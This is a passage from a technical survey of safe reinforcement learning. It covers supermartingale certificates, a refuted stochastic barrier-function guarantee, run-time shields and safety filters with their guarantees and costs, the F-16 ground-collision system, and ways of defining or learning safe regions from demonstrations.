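The theorem covers every ω-regular goal, meaning any goal on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check. This includes every goal written in linear temporal logic. Adding the automaton's memory to the state turns such a goal into a list of pairs of regions $(A,B)$. Each pair requires that if a run visits $A$ infinitely often, it also visits $B$ infinitely often. For example, the goal of leaving the lane for good is the pair where $A$ is the lane and $B$ is empty.

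A certificate for such a pair, called a Streett supermartingale, must fall by at least $\varepsilon$ on average at states in $A$ but not in $B$, and must not rise on average at states outside both sets. In $B$ it may rise freely, which allows further visits to $A$. These conditions need to hold only in a set $I$ that contains the starting states and that the policy never leaves.

Abate and colleagues give two reward designs for each pair:

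- **Reward for success.** The policy earns 1 in $B$ and in states from which it will never visit $A$ or $B$ again. It must reach these rewarded states with probability one from everywhere in $I$, and the expected time to do so must have a common upper limit for all states in $A$ outside $B$. The certificate is then $1/(1-\gamma) - V$.
- **Reward and penalty.** The policy earns $r_B$ in $B$ and pays a penalty in the rest of $A$, with discounting only at those states. The expected number of steps in $A$ before reaching $B$ must be at most some $H$ from every state in $I$, and $r_B$ must be large enough relative to the penalty. The certificate is then $r_B/(1-\gamma) - V$.

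The design with a penalty doesn't require knowing which states the policy will never leave, but its unusual discounting may complicate learning. In one example, with $H = 7$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward must be at least 8.4 times the penalty.

They tested both designs on a 20-by-20 grid with walls, where a move went in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and to each side with probability 1/6. For each of eight temporal logic goals, they compared a policy that succeeds almost surely with one that does not, and computed the value functions exactly. Every policy that succeeds almost surely produced valid certificates, and all the others failed the check. The model checker PRISM confirmed the success probabilities, which ranged from 2% to 83% for the policies that failed the check.

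A failed check does not show how close a policy is to success. Suppose 1% of runs end in a pit from which the robot cannot escape. In the pit, $V$ stays at 0 and $W$ stays at 100, so the required decrease is impossible. The check therefore rejects a policy that succeeds in 99% of runs as well as one that succeeds in 2%. In the yard, Shortcut would fail the check, although its reach-avoid probability is 0.99. The theorems establish a certificate only for policies that succeed almost surely, and only under the limits on expected time.

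Model checkers can already solve problems on a finite grid. The theorems extend to continuous states, but there a learner would have to approximate the value function, and a small error can invalidate the certificate. In the dock example, a robot 500 steps away lowers $W$ by only 0.0066 in one step, on a scale from 0 to 100. Abate and colleagues leave open how to correct such errors. Still, an engineer can check a learned function directly, and if it passes, the proof holds even when nobody has verified the theorem's assumptions.

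### Does every successful policy have a certificate?

*Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024) introduced the first supermartingale certificate for all ω-regular goals. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) extended the approach to prove that a policy meets such a goal with at least a given probability. These methods were sound but incomplete, so some successful policies had no certificate of the required form.

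Abate and Ichtchenko illustrate the gap with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. Whenever the gambler is in debt, the casino switches to a biased coin, and the gambler wins with probability only $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. With probability one, the gambler eventually falls into debt for good. But the expected time until the first debt is infinite, so no nonnegative function can decrease in expectation by a fixed amount at every step until then, and no ordinary Streett supermartingale exists.

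Their solution divides the proof into parts. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a safety supermartingale shows that a gambler in debt recovers with probability at most $0.8/1.2 = 2/3$. A weaker kind of arrival proof shows that a solvent gambler always falls into debt eventually. It uses the function $\max\{x+1, 0\}$, where $x$ is the gambler's wealth. While the gambler is solvent, this function does not rise on average, and it falls by 1 with probability 1/2 at each step. Since each recovery from debt has probability at most 2/3, the probability of infinitely many recoveries is zero.

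The general method divides any ω-regular goal in this way. For each pair $(A,B)$, it finds an additional region from which the probability of returning to $A$ stays below a constant less than 1. It then proves that the run always reaches $B$ or that region, unless the run leaves a larger set $I$. A safety supermartingale bounds the probability of leaving $I$.

Abate and Ichtchenko prove that on any countable state space, every policy that almost surely meets an ω-regular goal has such a certificate. If a policy succeeds with probability 0.95, certificates exist for every lower bound below 0.95, such as 0.949 or 0.9499. Kura and Unno (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Supermartingales for ω-Regular Verification*, had already found a complete certificate for almost-sure success, but its values are probability distributions. Abate and Ichtchenko's certificates use only ordinary numbers, which existing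 search methods require.

The result does not provide an algorithm for finding the certificate, because the completeness proof defines its regions using the return and success probabilities themselves, which are usually unknown. The full result also does not cover continuous states such as a drone's position and speed. The goal can still be divided into parts there, but the arrival proofs that the result also needs are known to be complete only for countable state spaces.

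### A published guarantee that was false

A condition on averages normally cannot guarantee that every run stays safe, but a theorem in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) appeared to give this guarantee for systems that move continuously under random noise. The theorem uses a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region. According to the theorem, if the controller always keeps the average rate of change of $h$ at or above $-h$, the system stays safe forever with probability one.

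*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a simple counterexample to the claim that these functions guarantee safety with probability one. Let a point move along a line by Brownian motion, which is random motion with no average drift, and let the safe region be $x \ge 0$ with $h(x) = x$. The average rate of change of $h$ is 0, which is at least $-x$ wherever $x$ is positive, so the barrier condition holds. But the noise eventually carries the point below 0 with probability one. If the point starts at 1 and its position has a standard deviation of 1 after one second, this happens within that second in 32% of runs and within 100 seconds in 92%.

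The error was in an induction over the successive times at which $h$ crosses a threshold in alternating directions. The proof established a bound on each interval between crossings and extended it to all times, which requires the intervals to cover all of time. Brownian motion crosses a threshold infinitely often in the first instant after reaching it, so the crossing times all coincide, and even infinitely many steps of the induction may not get past that instant.

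So and colleagues list five later works that relied on the false guarantee. Clark, who wrote the original paper, helped write the refutation.

The original paper also contained a guarantee for reciprocal barrier functions, which grow to infinity at the edge of the safe region. Its proof used the same induction, but the guarantee holds because So and colleagues proved it by another method. They then derived a corrected condition for $h$. If the noise does not vanish near the edge, the controller must push the system inwards with a force that grows without limit as $h$ approaches 0.

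Even a force that grows without limit near the edge may not keep the system inside the safe region. With constant noise of unit variance per second, an inward drift of $1/\sqrt{h}$ still lets the system reach the edge with positive probability, while a drift of $1/h$ prevents it. Real motors have limited force, so a machine subject to such noise cannot satisfy the corrected condition, and the realistic claim is a bound on its probability of leaving the safe region.

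### Wrong models and large systems

Even a correct certificate proves a bound only for the model. If the walk's true probability of moving up is 0.45 instead of 0.4, the risk from position 2 is 7.7%, about twice the 3.9% that the certificate allowed. The function $1.5^x$ then rises by 4% per step on average, so it is not a certificate for the real system.

Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, address this uncertainty by treating each unknown parameter as an extra state variable that never changes. A certificate can then depend on the parameter and prove the goal for every value in a given range. For the walk, such a certificate could show that the risk is at most 2.2% at 0.4 and at most 7.7% at 0.45, with intermediate bounds for the values in between. They implemented the method for polynomial models and tested it on random walks with continuous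 states. The proof still does not cover parameters outside the range or hazards that the model omits.

Scaling is the other practical limit, since the verifier's grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Polynomial methods avoid the grid, but a general polynomial of degree 8 has 45 terms in two variables and 125,970 in twelve. Mazouz and colleagues estimate that the amount of computation grows with the cube of this number, so the twelve-variable problem needs more than 20 billion times as much as the two-variable one. Neural certificates are easier to train for large systems, but according to Cao and colleagues, all existing ways of verifying them scale badly, and the loop may never find a certificate even when one exists.

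## Blocking unsafe actions at run time, and what it costs

A certificate proves that one finished policy meets a goal. Engineers can also place a component between the policy and the machine to check each action just before the machine carries it out. If the action could make failure unavoidable, the component substitutes a safer one. This works with any policy, including one that is still learning.

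Some researchers use a separate component to block the policy's unsafe actions at run time, while others train the policy to stay in the safe region on its own. The two approaches can be combined. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares treating the component as part of the environment, which lets the learner propose unsafe actions, with treating it as part of the policy, which limits the learner to safe policies. Researchers disagree about how much enforcement reduces performance.

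### The classical shield

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their shield allows an action exactly when every state it can lead to lies in the largest safe set, which the designer computes in advance on a finite model. If the policy proposes any other action, the shield replaces it with an allowed one. A variant called a pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from.

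In the earlier grid example, a car approaches a wall, and the driver can change its speed by at most one before each move. At distance 6 and speed 2, braking leads to distance 5 and speed 1, and holding the speed leads to distance 4 and speed 2. The shield allows both actions because the car can still stop from either state. Speeding up leads to distance 3 and speed 3, from which the car reaches the wall two steps later even if it brakes as hard as possible, so the shield blocks it. At distance 7, the shield would allow speeding up, because the car would then be at distance 4 and speed 3 and could still stop.

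Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe the two guarantees that make this shield attractive. With the shield in place, no policy that starts in a safe state can reach an unsafe one. The shield also never interferes with a policy that is already safe, because such a policy never takes an action that might make failure unavoidable.

### Safety filters on continuous systems

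*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) distinguishes shields from safety filters, which keep the original system, often one with continuous states, inside a controlled-invariant set. It describes three main kinds of filter. A predictive filter simulates the system forwards to check that it can still recover. A reachability filter computes the largest safe set in advance and intervenes when an action would take the system out of it. A barrier filter enforces the condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$ at every moment, usually by choosing the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

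A barrier filter can intervene well before it has to. For the car with $h = d - v^2/10$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed, the condition limits acceleration to

$$5\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right) \text{ m/s}^2.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a car travelling at 20 m/s may hold its speed when it is 60 m from the wall. At 50 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it must brake at the full 5 m/s². A reachability filter would not intervene until the car was about 40 m from the wall, then would brake as hard as possible. The barrier filter gives a smoother ride but rules out some safe behaviour.

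### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

Oh and colleagues proved that filtering need not harm learning, as many researchers have assumed it does, if the filter is good enough and the policy trains with it in place. A policy that takes no account of the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, and the system may then switch back and forth between the policy's commands and the filter's corrections.

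Let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the set of actions that are certain to keep the system in the largest safe set from state $s$. A perfect, or least-restrictive, filter $\phi$ satisfies two conditions in every state of that set:

$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \text{ for every action } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ if } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The filtered MDP is the environment as the learner experiences it with the filter switched on. If the learner proposes $a$, the reward and the next state are those of $\phi(s,a)$. The theorem makes three claims about learning in this environment:

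- The system stays in the largest safe set throughout training, whatever the learner proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with discounted, bounded rewards also converges here.
- A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected reward in the filtered MDP is, when it runs with the same filter, safe and within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

The first claim follows directly from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP, although the algorithm still needs its usual conditions, such as enough exploration. The third follows from comparing two Bellman equations. For any value function $V$,

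$$\max_{a} \Big\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big] \Big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big] \Big\}.$$

The two sides are equal because the filter can output every safe action and no unsafe ones. For example, suppose speeding up has value 10, holding the speed has value 5 and braking has value 1. If speeding up is unsafe and the filter replaces it with braking, the learner's three choices have values 1, 5 and 1. The maximum is 5, the value of the best safe action. Both equations define contractions, so each has only one solution, and the best filtered value equals the best safe value in every state.

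The theorem assumes that the largest safe set is known and non-empty, that the filter for it is perfect, that every training run starts inside it, and that the dynamics stay the same over time. If the filter protects a smaller controlled-invariant set, the same argument shows only that the learner loses no performance compared with the best policy that stays in that set. For example, the earlier four-second rule would keep the car farther from the wall than necessary.

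The comparison also covers only other safe policies. In the yard, a perfect filter rules out Edge, which is more punctual than Long. This loss of punctuality comes from the goal of never entering the lane, so training a safe policy without a filter would not avoid it.

### Filtering in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem with a simulated two-wheeled robot in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the robot had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earned reward for driving fast along a circle inside a wall. The robot's observations contained 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many to calculate the largest safe set exactly. They therefore used the discounted reachability method of Fisac and colleagues to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates safety.

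They built two filters from these. A value-based filter used the network's estimate to accept or reject an action. A rollout filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the robot came almost to a stop without a violation. A stopped robot is safe in both tasks, so this check is reliable even if the fallback policy is poor.

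Each method had five training runs, of 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. With the rollout filter, the robot had no violations in any run. With the value-based filter, it had some because the network made errors, but fewer than with unfiltered CPO or unfiltered soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm. Final rewards with both filters matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods. On Circle, the rollout filter gave the highest reward and fastest learning, probably because driving faster brings the robot closer to the wall and the filter prevented the resulting crashes.

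The count of zero violations covers only the task policy's training. The fallback policy was trained separately for two million steps, 20 times the number used to train the task policy on Goal. The rollout filter also relied on a simulator that matched the test environment, and no simulator matches a real robot exactly.

The results support the safety claim more directly than the optimality claim. The rollout filter rejects an action if its own fallback policy cannot stop the robot in time, even when another policy could. The experiments also compared rewards with those of other algorithms, not with the best safe policy. In general, the system may fail if a filter accepts a state from which failure is unavoidable, and the policy may lose reward if the filter rejects a recoverable state.

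### Adding the filter before or after training

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) measures the difference between training a policy with a filter and adding one afterwards. Its method, PS2-RL, starts from a small set of states around an equilibrium, such as a drone's hover, where a simple controller can provably keep the system. A learned backup policy steers the system towards this set from farther away. The protected region is all states from which the backup policy reaches the small set within a fixed time without a violation. This approach avoids computing the largest safe set.

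The backup policy doesn't need its own safety proof, because the filter simulates it from the current state and checks the result. A poor backup policy only makes the protected region smaller. In a separate test, which used a vehicle with three state variables and a longer simulation time, the protected region covered 98% of the largest safe set on the cross-section that Yun and colleagues examined.

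The task policy then learns with a final layer that replaces each proposed action $\pi(x)$ with the closest permitted one:

$$\min_u \|u - \pi(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier conditions along the backup run}.$$

The layer is differentiable, so the learning algorithm can calculate how changing the proposed action would affect the corrected one. This makes the filter part of the policy, whereas Oh and colleagues treat it as part of the environment.

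In the main test, a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop. The top of the loop was 3.5 m high, but the quadrotor had to stay below 3 m, so no safe policy could follow the loop exactly. Each method had ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

| Method | Typical position error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL, learned backup policy | 0.59 m | 100% |
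| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup policy | 1.34 m | 100% |
| MPS, another method with a recovery policy | 1.99 m | 100% |
| CBF-RL, with a barrier filter | 3.71 m | 100% |
| SAC with a high penalty | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| SAC with a learned penalty | 1.94 m | 58.6% |
| CPO | 10.62 m | 70.0% |

The four methods that enforce safety at run time were safe in every episode, but their errors differed by a factor of six. Much of the error added by enforcement therefore depends on the filter's design. The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one, so the task policy had more room to fly near the ceiling with the learned backup.

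Yun and colleagues also removed the filter after training, and no episodes were safe because the policy had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. When they trained a policy without the filter and added it only afterwards, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse. These results support training with the filter, as Oh and colleagues recommend, and show that it must stay on after training.

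The filter needed 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor, and training the task policy took 12.75 hours. Adding two side walls nearly tripled the number of constraints but raised the decision time only to 0.82 milliseconds. The safety guarantee assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic, so it does not cover gusts of wind.

### Why no shield can be perfect for a risk threshold

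A classical shield blocks every avoidable risk, however small. It would rule out Shortcut, which has a 1% chance of entering the lane, even if the yard manager accepted that risk.

A common alternative, the δ-shield, allows an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by at most a factor of $1/\delta$. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever entering the unsafe region from state $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ the lowest probability after taking action $a$. The shield allows $a$ if $\delta\, Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s)$. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk.

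Such a shield can exceed the manager's overall limit because it keeps no record of earlier risks. In an example adapted from Heck and colleagues, a robot passes three corners, and cutting a corner has a 10% chance of sending it into the lane. It can take the first two corners slowly and safely, but the third always carries that risk. Before each of the first two corners, the lowest achievable risk is therefore 10%, and cutting the corner raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. A shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows the robot to cut both. The total risk is then 27.1%, which exceeds a limit of 20%.

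Remembering past risks does not fully solve the problem. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can both keep every policy within a given risk limit and leave alone every policy whose total risk is already within that limit.

Suppose the robot arrives at the north gate or the south gate, each with probability 0.5. At either gate it can wait, which is safe, or rush through, which always takes it into the lane. The probability of entering the lane must not exceed 0.5. A policy that rushes at only one gate stays within this limit, but a policy that rushes at both enters the lane in every run.

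When the robot arrives at the north gate and proposes to rush, the shield has to allow or block the action without information about what the policy would have done at the south gate. Blocking the action interferes with the safe policy that rushes only at the north gate. If the shield allows it, it must block rushing at the south gate to keep the total risk within the limit, which interferes with the safe policy that rushes only at the south gate.

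The conflict arises because a probability depends on all possible runs, while a shield observes only one. Heck and colleagues extend the example to every probability limit strictly between 0 and 1 by adding a random first step. At a limit of 0 the conflict disappears, because a policy that takes any avoidable risk is already unsafe.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues define three shields that each give up part of one guarantee. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would act as safely as possible in all the runs that did not happen. It adds up the extra risk that the policy has taken on the present run and allows the next action while

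$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,a_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big) \le \nu - V_{\min}(s_0),$$

where $\nu$ is the risk limit and $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$. Rushing at either gate contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is within the limit. The optimistic shield therefore never interferes with a safe policy, but it also allows the policy that rushes at both gates.

A pessimistic shield assumes that the policy behaves as dangerously as possible in all other runs. It allows a risky action only if the policy has acted safely enough in the current run to offset that assumed danger. In the example, it blocks rushing at both gates. This guarantees that the policy stays within the limit, but it interferes with many safe policies.

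A saturated shield also guarantees the limit, but permitting any further policy would break that limit. One saturated shield permits rushing only at the north gate, another only at the south gate, and a third at each gate with probability up to one half. None of these is more permissive overall than the others, so the designer has to choose which safe policies to favour.

Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues give no direct way to compute one. They approach one by starting from the classical shield and going through a record of proposed actions, adding each action to the allowed set if even the most dangerous policy the enlarged set permits would stay within the limit. The offline version uses an existing log, while the online version updates the shield after each run. Updating during a run would be unsafe, because the shield would permit rushing at whichever gate the robot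 reached.

The experiments used four models with up to 87,000 states. The table shows results for a policy that ignores safety. For each shield, the first figure is the risk with it in place, and the second is the share of the policy's choices that the shield allowed.

| Task and risk limit | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% | 10%, 20% |
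| Power management, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5%, 85% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20%, 66% |
| Larger drone delivery, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20%, 74% |

The additive δ-shield limits the increase in risk by a fixed amount instead of a factor. It often either blocked as much as the classical shield or did nothing, but on the larger drone task it stayed within the limit and was more permissive than the new shields. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one.

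The new shields need more computing resources than the classical shield. The online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, including the simulation, while the classical shield handled 2,200 to 2,900. The online shield also used up to 432 megabytes of memory, compared with at most 11. These requirements are modest for many machines. All these shields also assume a fully known MDP, which is a stronger limitation.

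### Shields for models with unknown probabilities

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed shields for models in which each transition probability is known only to lie in a certain range. They also avoid the conflict at the two gates by requiring more information from the policy. At each step, the policy has a risk budget $y$ and must choose both an action and a budget $v(s')$ for every possible next state. For a policy that chooses without randomness, the shield allows the choice if

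$$\max_{P} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \le y,$$

where the maximum covers all the transition probabilities in the permitted ranges. The budget for a state can't be lower than the risk that is unavoidable there.

In the yard example, the initial budget is 0.5. A policy that rushes at the north gate assigns a budget of 1 to that gate and 0 to the south gate, so the average is 0.5. A policy that rushes at the south gate does the reverse. The shield can allow both because each policy divides the risk between the gates before it arrives. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy that follows the shield is safe and that, if the unavoidable risks are calculated exactly, the shield does not exclude the best safe policy.

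The risk ranges come from sampling each action in a simulator. Fewer trials give wider ranges, and a robust shield must assume the highest risk in each range, so it is more cautious when data are scarce.

Tests on two versions each of a streaming task, a grid with bombs and a Pacman game showed this trade-off. Shields that used simple estimates of the probabilities often broke the risk limit with small and moderate samples, while the robust shields met it. But with few samples, the robust shields led to lower rewards, and sometimes no robust shield could meet the limit. As the samples grew towards 20,000 per action in each state, rewards with the robust shields approached those with a shield that used the true probabilities. Each safety evaluation covered only 15 episodes, so the evidence for very low risks comes mainly from the proof.

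A learner without a simulator has to collect its data in the real environment. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the model and the shield during training, by default every 1,000 episodes. They assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. An early shield can be so cautious that the learner never collects the data needed to relax it. The learner therefore takes a random action at 5% of steps, even if the shield would block it, so the method does not guarantee safety during training.

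In one environment, an agent earned reward for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. Without a shield, its policy earned 30.4 on average but ended up with a 99.2% chance of failure. With a shield that knew the true probabilities, it earned 19.9 and had a 4.5% chance of failure. With the adaptive shield, which did not know those probabilities, the chance of failure was 3.9%, but the policy earned 8.3, less than half as much as with the informed shield.

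Safety also depended on the length of the shield's look-ahead. In another environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the dangerous road and failed in 40% of runs. With 100 steps, it took the safe road and never failed.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, look further ahead without a model of the environment by learning the probability that a whole manoeuvre, such as driving to the next intersection, will be safe. Their shield then scales the policy's chance of choosing each manoeuvre in proportion to this probability. If the policy is equally likely to choose two manoeuvres, one 90% safe and the other 10% safe, the shield changes their probabilities to 90% and 10%. On a large simulated city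 map, learning these estimates during training led to 87% fewer violations than using the same manoeuvres without a shield, and 83% fewer than using a learned penalty. The shield still allows dangerous manoeuvres some of the time, so it doesn't guarantee safety.

### The F-16's ground-collision system

Run-time enforcement already protects fighter pilots. A pilot who is distracted, disoriented, or unconscious from high acceleration can crash an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control and pulls the aircraft up when a crash is imminent.

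The automatic ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in September 2014 resembles a least-restrictive filter. According to Air Combat Command, it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. In its first save, it recovered an aircraft from a steep attack dive "at the very last possible second", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

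Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. This is good evidence that a filter can protect a real machine from the errors of a policy that the filter's designers did not train and cannot verify, in this case a human pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes, but the laboratory helped develop it.

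A count of saves leaves out unnecessary interventions and crashes the system failed to prevent, so it cannot establish a failure rate. It also provides little evidence about whether enforcement slows learning, because the pilots are not reinforcement learners. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override the system, so its protection is conditional. A shield's guarantee covers every policy only if the policy cannot switch the shield off.

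## Where the safe region comes from, and what it leaves out

Every criterion so far takes the region as given, so a policy can meet its goal perfectly and still cause harm that the region's definition doesn't cover. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) raised a more basic doubt about whether a set of states can express safety at all.

In Moldovan and Abbeel's smallest example, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state. One keeps at least an 80% chance of being able to get home, while the other ends in a trap with probability one. The shared state and action are therefore neither safe nor unsafe in themselves. Moldovan and Abbeel explain that safety depends on which states a policy visits and how often it visits them.

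Suppose that each time the robot drives over a certain kerb in the yard, its axle breaks with probability 0.2. Three policies all take this action at the same place, but they repeat it a different number of times. The axle stays intact with probability 0.8 if the policy crosses the kerb once and 0.11 if it crosses ten times. If the policy keeps crossing, the axle will eventually break.

The usual reply is to add memory to the state. If the state includes the number of crossings so far, the region "at most one crossing" separates the first policy from the others. But a counter from 0 to 10 turns 1,000 states into 11,000, and a yes/no record for each of 20 kerbs multiplies the number of states by about a million. A learner needs data on all of these states, and the designer has to know in advance which past events matter.

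A second reply is that "the axle is intact" is already a region, and defining it doesn't require a count of crossings. The number of crossings affects only the probability of leaving that region. On this view, the example counts against sorting states and actions into allowed and forbidden ones, but not against region goals themselves. The same difficulty prevents any shield from being perfect for a risk threshold.

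### Being able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel's own criterion replaces the list of dangers with a home state $s_0$. A robot explores with one policy until someone recalls it at time $T$, then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy with

$$\Pr(\text{the robot reaches } s_0 \text{ after the recall}) \ge \delta.$$

The probability covers both chance events and the robot's uncertainty about its surroundings. A robot helicopter meets the criterion if it can probably still land safely whenever the experimenters end the test.

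Two simpler versions of this criterion fail. The first requires only that a way home exist. Suppose it leads north in half of the maps the robot considers possible and west in the other half. A way home certainly exists, but the robot does not know which direction to take. The second uses the average of the possible maps. Suppose a gate on the way home is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. In the average map, each attempt succeeds with probability one half, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get through eventually, when its true chance is only 50%.

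Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their algorithm therefore uses the average map but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty,

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\big[\min\{0,\ P(s' \mid s,a) - \mathbb{E}[P(s' \mid s,a)]\}\big],$$

where the expectations are over the possible maps. For the gate, the penalty is −0.5 per attempt. The result never overstates the chance of return, but it can be too cautious. In their grid tests, the penalty was about twice as large as necessary.

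The experiment tested the method on a simulated rover with real terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could drive into craters that it could not leave. The table shows how much 15,000 steps reduced the uncertainty of its terrain map, measured as entropy.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in map uncertainty |
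|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater.

With this criterion, the designer doesn't have to list every crater, but it covers only harm that stops the robot from returning. A yard robot could knock over a worker, drive home, and still satisfy the criterion.

### Regions from engineers and from demonstrations

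Engineers specify most of the regions in use. ACAS X, for example, defines a near mid-air collision by exact limits in feet, which anyone can inspect and dispute. Other failures are easy to recognize but hard to define. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm spilling the contents of a bag.

An alternative is to infer the region from experts' behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define this task as using recordings of what experts do to recover the implicit constraints they follow. If the fastest route crosses a strip of ground and every skilled driver goes around it, the strip is probably forbidden.

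The inferred region usually differs from the one the expert had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealized conditions, the method recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, not only the states in which failure has happened. In the earlier example of a car that needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, a careful driver never hits the wall and never travels at 20 m/s when the wall is 30 m away, so the recordings can't show which of the two the driver was trying to avoid.

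The proof compares the expert with a learner that seeks the same reward without any constraint and behaves randomly enough to visit every state. A classifier learns to tell their states apart. Its best possible score for a state is

$$\hat c(s) = \log \frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where $\rho$ measures how often each of them visits the state. The score is infinite exactly where the expert never goes. If the expert visits every state from which safety is possible, the remaining states are the complement of the largest safe set.

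Learning the region from demonstrations is convenient for an engineer who wants to protect the same machine, because it removes the need for a reachability calculation. But the region may not suit another machine or other conditions. A region learned from drivers on ice is far too cautious for a dry road. Using a dry-road region as a filter on ice without recalculating it can be dangerous, because the filter will accept a car at 20 m/s that is 50 m from the wall and can't stop. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning regions from several machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all of them forbid, which should approximate the true failure set.

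Demonstrations also rarely cover every safe state. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) notes that safe states missing from the demonstrations can end up in the forbidden set. If every recorded delivery in the yard used the Long route, a learner could classify the rest of the yard as forbidden.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, look for more direct evidence of what is forbidden. Their method learns a model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations, then simulates small changes to the expert's actions. If a change would have earned more reward, the method treats it as violating a constraint, because an optimal expert would otherwise have made it. This works only if the reward is known and the expert is optimal. For example,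 if a driver takes a detour out of habit, the method would wrongly classify the shorter road as forbidden.

The method was tested on four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles. The overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area, averaged 0.707. An earlier method, ICSDICE, reached 0.425, although it also had data from policies that might break the constraint. Each method had to label 15% of positions as unsafe, so the comparison tests the shape and position of the learned region more than its size. When a planner used the learned regions, the robot spent between 4% and 9% of its time in the true unsafe region, compared with between 14% and 21% with ICSDICE. Even when the planner had the true region, the robot spent up to 6% of its time there because it sometimes clipped corners.

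Learning a set of states also can't recover a rule about the order of events. *ILCL* (2025) addresses this by inferring temporal logic constraints from demonstrations.

### Reading a region off an existing policy

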